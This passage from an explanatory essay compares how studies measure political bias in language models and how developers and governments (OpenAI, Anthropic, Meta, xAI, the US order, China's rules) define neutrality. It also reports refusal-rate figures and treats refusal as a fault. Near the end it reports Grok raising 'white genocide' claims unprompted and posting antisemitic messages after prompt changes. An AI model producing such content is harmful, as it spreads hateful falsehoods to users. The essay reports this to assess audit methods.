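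An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. The post's author had two newer models rescore the answers in the last row, and 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. OpenAI and Anthropic made both the two judges and the models being scored, although the author also checked samples of the basic labels by hand.

### Six models on Swedish politics

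A team led by Chalmers University of Technology ran a much larger test before Sweden's election in September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions, with neutral, positive and negative versions of each combination. The six models wrote about 148,000 texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each one on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposition to entirely against it.

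With the neutral prompts, at least half of the texts were neutral or mixed on 77 of the 107 propositions for GPT, 31 for Claude and 9 for Grok. Grok more often wrote texts that only supported the proposition, and it was more conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender. On introducing a third legal gender, its average position was −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), while the other models averaged 0.83.

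For 97 of the propositions, the researchers also had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a large centre-left party, but the differences in their distance from each party weren't statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that the models favour no party.

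The data support that conclusion less firmly than the title suggests. The researchers gave every party a score of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposition, never 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposition, a distance of 1 from a party with only mild positions and 2 from a party with only strong ones. It would therefore seem closest to the mildest party, whatever that party stood for. The "neutral" prompts weren't fully neutral either. One example was a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording may be one reason why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 propositions. The researchers also hadn't finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones.

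### Why the two tests disagree

GPT was the most one-sided model in the Post's test but the most neutral in the Swedish one. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and GPT-5.5 included both sides far more often without the Post's instructions.

How an answer is judged also depends on the country, because Swedish politics is further to the left on taxes and welfare than US politics. An answer in favour of publicly funded health care counts as left-leaning in the US but would hardly distinguish one Swedish party from another. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* cites a similar study in the US in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

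The two tests also measure different things. Suppose a model writes ten texts about a wealth tax, five entirely in favour and five entirely against. Its average position is 0, which is in the middle under the Swedish method, but none of the ten texts would count as balanced under the Post's method. A text that argues for the tax at length and includes one sentence against it would count as containing both sides in the Post's test but as "mostly pro" in the Swedish one.

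The results for Grok are more consistent. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, including an exclusively right-leaning one on trans rights, and it was the most conservative model on gender in the Swedish test. Because this difference between models appeared in two countries and two kinds of task, it is better evidence than either test's overall result.

### False balance

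When the Post asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Its answer would score well if any answer containing both sides counted as balanced. But most Republicans don't support conquest either, so presenting it as one side of a normal political debate makes it seem more acceptable than it is. An answer is falsely balanced when it includes a position that doesn't belong there or gives a weak position too much weight.

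OvertonBench has no safeguard against the first problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define the Overton window as the set of reasonable answers, but in practice they include the view of every group their software finds, and nobody checks the evidence for those views. Without weights, a group of three counts as much as a group of thirty. Weighting by popularity reduces the penalty for leaving out a rare view, but a model still gains by including a false one.

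Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to include in an answer by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its view represented. With room for four positions, a view held by a quarter of the public would be included. This rule is clear and works in any country, although someone still has to choose k. They accept that it would admit some dangerous ideas, but argue that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They would make exceptions only for cases such as incitement to violence.

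That rule is reasonable for disputes about values, the only kind they tested. It fails on questions of fact in the same way as the behavioural criterion for settled questions. If a fifth of the public believes that vaccines cause autism, an answer with room for five positions would have to include that belief. Factual claims need a test based on evidence or expert agreement.

Suppose 95 of 100 economists expect a tariff to raise prices and five don't. Giving each side a paragraph of equal length would suggest that the profession is evenly split, so the answer should give the numbers or mention the minority briefly. Equal space is easier to defend when people disagree about values, even if the public splits 70/30, because popularity can't settle those disagreements.

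Developers already influence which positions an assistant will present. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) told 27 models to take on extreme political personas and write essays on the propositions of the Political Compass Test. DeepSeek-R1's essays covered about 1% of the compass, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's covered 67%. Most models voiced strongly left-liberal views when told to, but rarely voiced authoritarian views or ones that combined free markets with social liberalism. Some of these gaps may arise because a model plays personas poorly rather than because it was trained to avoid a position, but users get a narrower range of views either way.

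Leaving the decision to users is also a problem, because people who feel strongly about an issue may see any mention of the other side as false balance. Some participants in Stray and colleagues' study criticised balanced answers for treating both sides as legitimate. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin", although vouchers divide Americans and the dispute is largely about values. A developer who removed positions whenever enough users complained would mostly remove the ones those users disagreed with.

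## What developers and governments require

Developers' published rules generally call for models to override the opinions in their training text on settled facts and basic rights, and to abstain on disputed political questions, usually by giving balanced answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all describe their aims in roughly these terms, and none of them asks its model to voice opinions in proportion to public support. Governments differ more. The United States wants the models it buys to be neutral, while China requires models offered to its public to uphold official values.

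### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what both allow.

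The Spec's best-known rule on politics is older and comes from a section of the 2025 version headed "Assume an objective point of view". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". The same version told the model to give each view attention according to its factual support, and to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Its sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes. Libertarian Guide's *OpenAI* points out that the Spec was not entirely viewpoint-neutral, since it also barred the model from praising violent extremism or producing hateful content about protected groups. These rules override opinions in the training text, though few people would object to them.

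Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles. He quotes a passage that argues for restraint because a model that acts on its own guess about people's true wishes, or about the right future for society, replaces their judgement with its own. The model may raise facts and consequences that a user has overlooked, but the user decides.

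However, one of the new defaults, under "care", is that models should follow relevant social and professional norms. A norm is partly an opinion that most people in some group share, so a model that follows norms reflects that group's opinions to some extent. On alcohol, for example, it would have to decide whether the relevant norms were American or Jordanian.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side and keeps quiet about personal politics. It limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome.

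Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives more specific rules. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints, in words their supporters would recognise. The post doesn't specify whether "consensus" means agreement among experts or the public.

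Anthropic puts these rules into Claude's system prompt and trains the model on them. In character training, reinforcement learning rewards replies that better match written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is not to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. This is in tension with the promise to argue either side on request, since a good persuasive essay might change people's views and be used as propaganda. Claude's low refusal rates suggest that it doesn't apply this trait broadly. The rules apply to Anthropic's own platforms, and companies that build on Claude can configure it to express their own views within the usage policy.

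### Meta and xAI

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet. Its stated goal was to remove bias, so that Llama could explain both sides of a contentious issue without passing judgement or favouring some views over others. Under this goal, the model abstains by giving balanced answers. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. It also said Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Meta's explanation for the left lean is at best incomplete, because post-training also changes models' opinions.

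xAI says that Grok should be maximally truth-seeking, which sounds more like a commitment to override popular error than to abstain. Its published prompts ask for both. Prompts from July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all parties, and to set aside a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. They also told it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and one version told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. An instruction to distrust one kind of source is itself a slant, whatever one thinks of the media.

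### How Anthropic scores even-handedness

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests that take opposite sides of the same topic. One request might ask for an essay in favour of Democratic health policy, and its partner for an essay in favour of Republican health policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including arguments, stories, jokes and requests for evidence. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes how the company built and scored the set.

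A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both replies and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality and execution, and explanations on coverage, clarity and accuracy. Anthropic records the grader's probability for "similarly helpful" and counts the pair as even-handed if this exceeds 0.5. The score is the percentage of pairs that are even-handed.

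Two further measures apply to each reply separately. The grader rates on a five-point scale how far a reply hedges or acknowledges counterarguments. Anthropic counts the replies rated 4 or 5, and counts refusals in a similar way.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies with opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
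| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(A dash means that Anthropic's text gives no figure.)

The comparison between companies is rough. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's prompt included instructions to follow the rules that the test measures. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the results, so GPT-5's 89% may understate how even-handed ChatGPT is.

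Because Claude was grading Claude, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, but that figure is high partly because most pairs pass. If each grader independently passed 90% of pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

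The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude failed both kinds. Claude's stricter grading seems closer to the test's purpose, but the disagreement means that Llama's 66% depends partly on the grader.

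### What a high score leaves untested

The score doesn't show which side a model favours. Sonnet 4.5's 94% means that about 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The left might have got the better reply in 41 and the right in 40, or the left in all 81, and the score would be the same. If failures were equally likely to favour either side, chance would rarely produce a split more lopsided than about 50 to 31. Publishing the split would show whether the failures reflected a political lean or chance.

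The threshold also hides the size of any difference. A model whose pairs all got a probability of 0.51 for "similarly helpful" would score 100%, and one whose pairs all got 0.49 would score 0%.

A model can also help both sides equally without giving balanced answers. It can pass every pair by writing a wholly one-sided essay for each user who asks for one. Most prompts in the set ask for a particular position, so the score is weak evidence of how the model answers someone who simply asks whether abortion should be legal. This is one reason a model can do well on this test and badly on the Washington Post's, which counted the sides within each answer.

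Accuracy can lower a model's score. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that a policy reduced crime, a paired prompt asks for evidence that it didn't, and nearly all good studies support the first claim. An honest model will give a stronger first reply, and the grader may call the pair uneven. To pass, the model would have to pad the weak case or leave evidence out of the strong one. The criteria include accuracy for explanations, but nobody has shown how the grader weighs it against equal strength.

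Anthropic also acknowledges that its test covers only current American politics, looks only at single replies to short prompts, and gives every topic equal weight however much the public cares about it. Stray and colleagues criticise company evaluations for using opaque methods, testing only for an American liberal-conservative slant, and not asking people what they think of the answers. The last two complaints are sound, but the one about opacity seems unfair to Anthropic, which has published its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to reuse.

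### OpenAI's list of biased behaviours

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side when several are legitimate, and refusing without a valid reason.

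Combined bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote didn't score zero. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, but more on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts pulled them further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did.

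*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets certain behaviours. Listing behaviours is useful because outsiders can debate each one and check for it. But the list can't determine which viewpoints are "legitimate", and evaluators need to know that to judge whether coverage is one-sided.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the figure would be low even if political answers were often slanted. If about 5.75% of ChatGPT conversations were political, the share Anthropic reports for Claude, the estimate would imply bias in fewer than 0.2% of political replies. That is still low, but it relies on a grader that may miss differences in emphasis. OpenAI also excluded behaviour tied to web search, which affects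 many questions about current candidates.

Both companies use "neutral" to describe a model that discusses politics without giving its own opinion. They count refusal as a fault, so a model that declined every political question would fail both companies' tests.

### The American order on federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

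The neutrality principle has a large exception. Developers may build in partisan or ideological judgements if the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. The order also directs the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In Fisher, Appel and colleagues' terms, such disclosure is closer to transparency than to neutrality. On a literal reading, an agency could buy an openly slanted model if it was truthful and users could readily see its slant.

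The budget office issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. Agencies must obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy, a model card and instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more detail about training and evaluations. The memorandum gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Any president can revoke an executive order without Congress, so the requirement could disappear or its examples could change after an election.

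The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, but it may still influence those products, because a developer that sells much the same model to everyone has little reason to make a politically different version for civil servants. Stray and colleagues write that companies reacted to the mandate by tuning their models to do well on neutrality evaluations. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its political bias results as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had assessed political bias in its models since February 2025, before the order, so the campaign can't be the only reason for its work.

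### China's rules on content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. It prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also prohibits ethnic hatred, discrimination and obscenity, which many other governments restrict. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

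China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these requirements into tests in a technical document published in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A provider therefore can't comply by having its model refuse every sensitive question, because the model must answer some of them acceptably.

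This override seems to cover a limited range of subjects. On surveys of culture and personal values, several Chinese models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, so a model can satisfy the censors even if many of the views it expresses come from elsewhere.

### When a government defines neutrality

A neutrality rule that requires a model to give the same help to a senator's supporters and opponents works the same way whichever party governs. China's rule against undermining the socialist system is a demand for particular content, and it protects one side of the argument by name. The American and Chinese governments also have different powers over developers. An American company that rejects the order's terms loses federal contracts, while a company that rejects China's rules can't lawfully offer its service to the Chinese public.

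The American order only partly passes the test of changing places. Its two principles are general, and a model that promoted the president's party would break them too. But its account of DEI includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, which involve questions of fact as well as ideology. In a hypothetical study, researchers send employers identical CVs under two groups of names, and one group gets replies 10% of the time and the other 7%. The first principle requires a model to report that gap. If the model adds that many sociologists would call the gap systemic racism, one official might consider this an accurate statement about sociologists, while another might consider it dogma. The order makes vendors liable for the cost of removing a model if the agency cancels the contract over an uncorrected violation, so a cautious developer may have its model leave the sentence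 out.

This supports the objection that a government takes a position when it defines neutrality. A government buying a model cannot entirely avoid doing so, because it has to describe what it wants. Even "treat both parties alike" is a position, though a much less intrusive one than a list of approved conclusions. The objection is stronger when an order names one side's doctrines as the example of bias. An order that defined violations only by procedure, such as unequal help on paired requests, would give officials less room to punish answers they disliked. A court or a later administration would also find it easier to apply consistently.

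### Checking conduct against the rule

A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but not always of how its models behave. When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully meet the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

xAI's record shows how far conduct can depart from stated aims. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts in response. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had added instructions such as not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and removed it. By November, Anthropic's test gave Grok 4 a score of 96%. Publishing the prompts let outsiders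 see some of the instructions, but it didn't prevent the second failure, and a good average on one day wouldn't reveal the next bad update.

To show that a model meets a neutrality rule, a developer would first have to make the rule specific enough to test. An auditor can check a rule such as "Requests from opposite sides get equally strong help, and failures don't favour one side", but "No political bias in any direction" is too vague. The auditor should test the product as people use it, with its system prompt, memory and web search switched on, because ChatGPT's memory slightly shifted its election answers towards users' own parties. The test also needs to include multi-turn conversations, and someone has to repeat it after each update.

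Company graders can't establish that people on both sides would accept the result, so the audit should include human readers who disagree with each other. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Developers can therefore act on such complaints with little effort, but someone still has to check the same answers for accuracy.

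The corresponding evidence for a government's rule is how officials apply it. If an agency rejects a model for favouring the opposition, it should be able to show that a model favouring the government equally would have failed the same test. Outsiders could check this if the agency published the test questions, the results and the reasons for each rejection.
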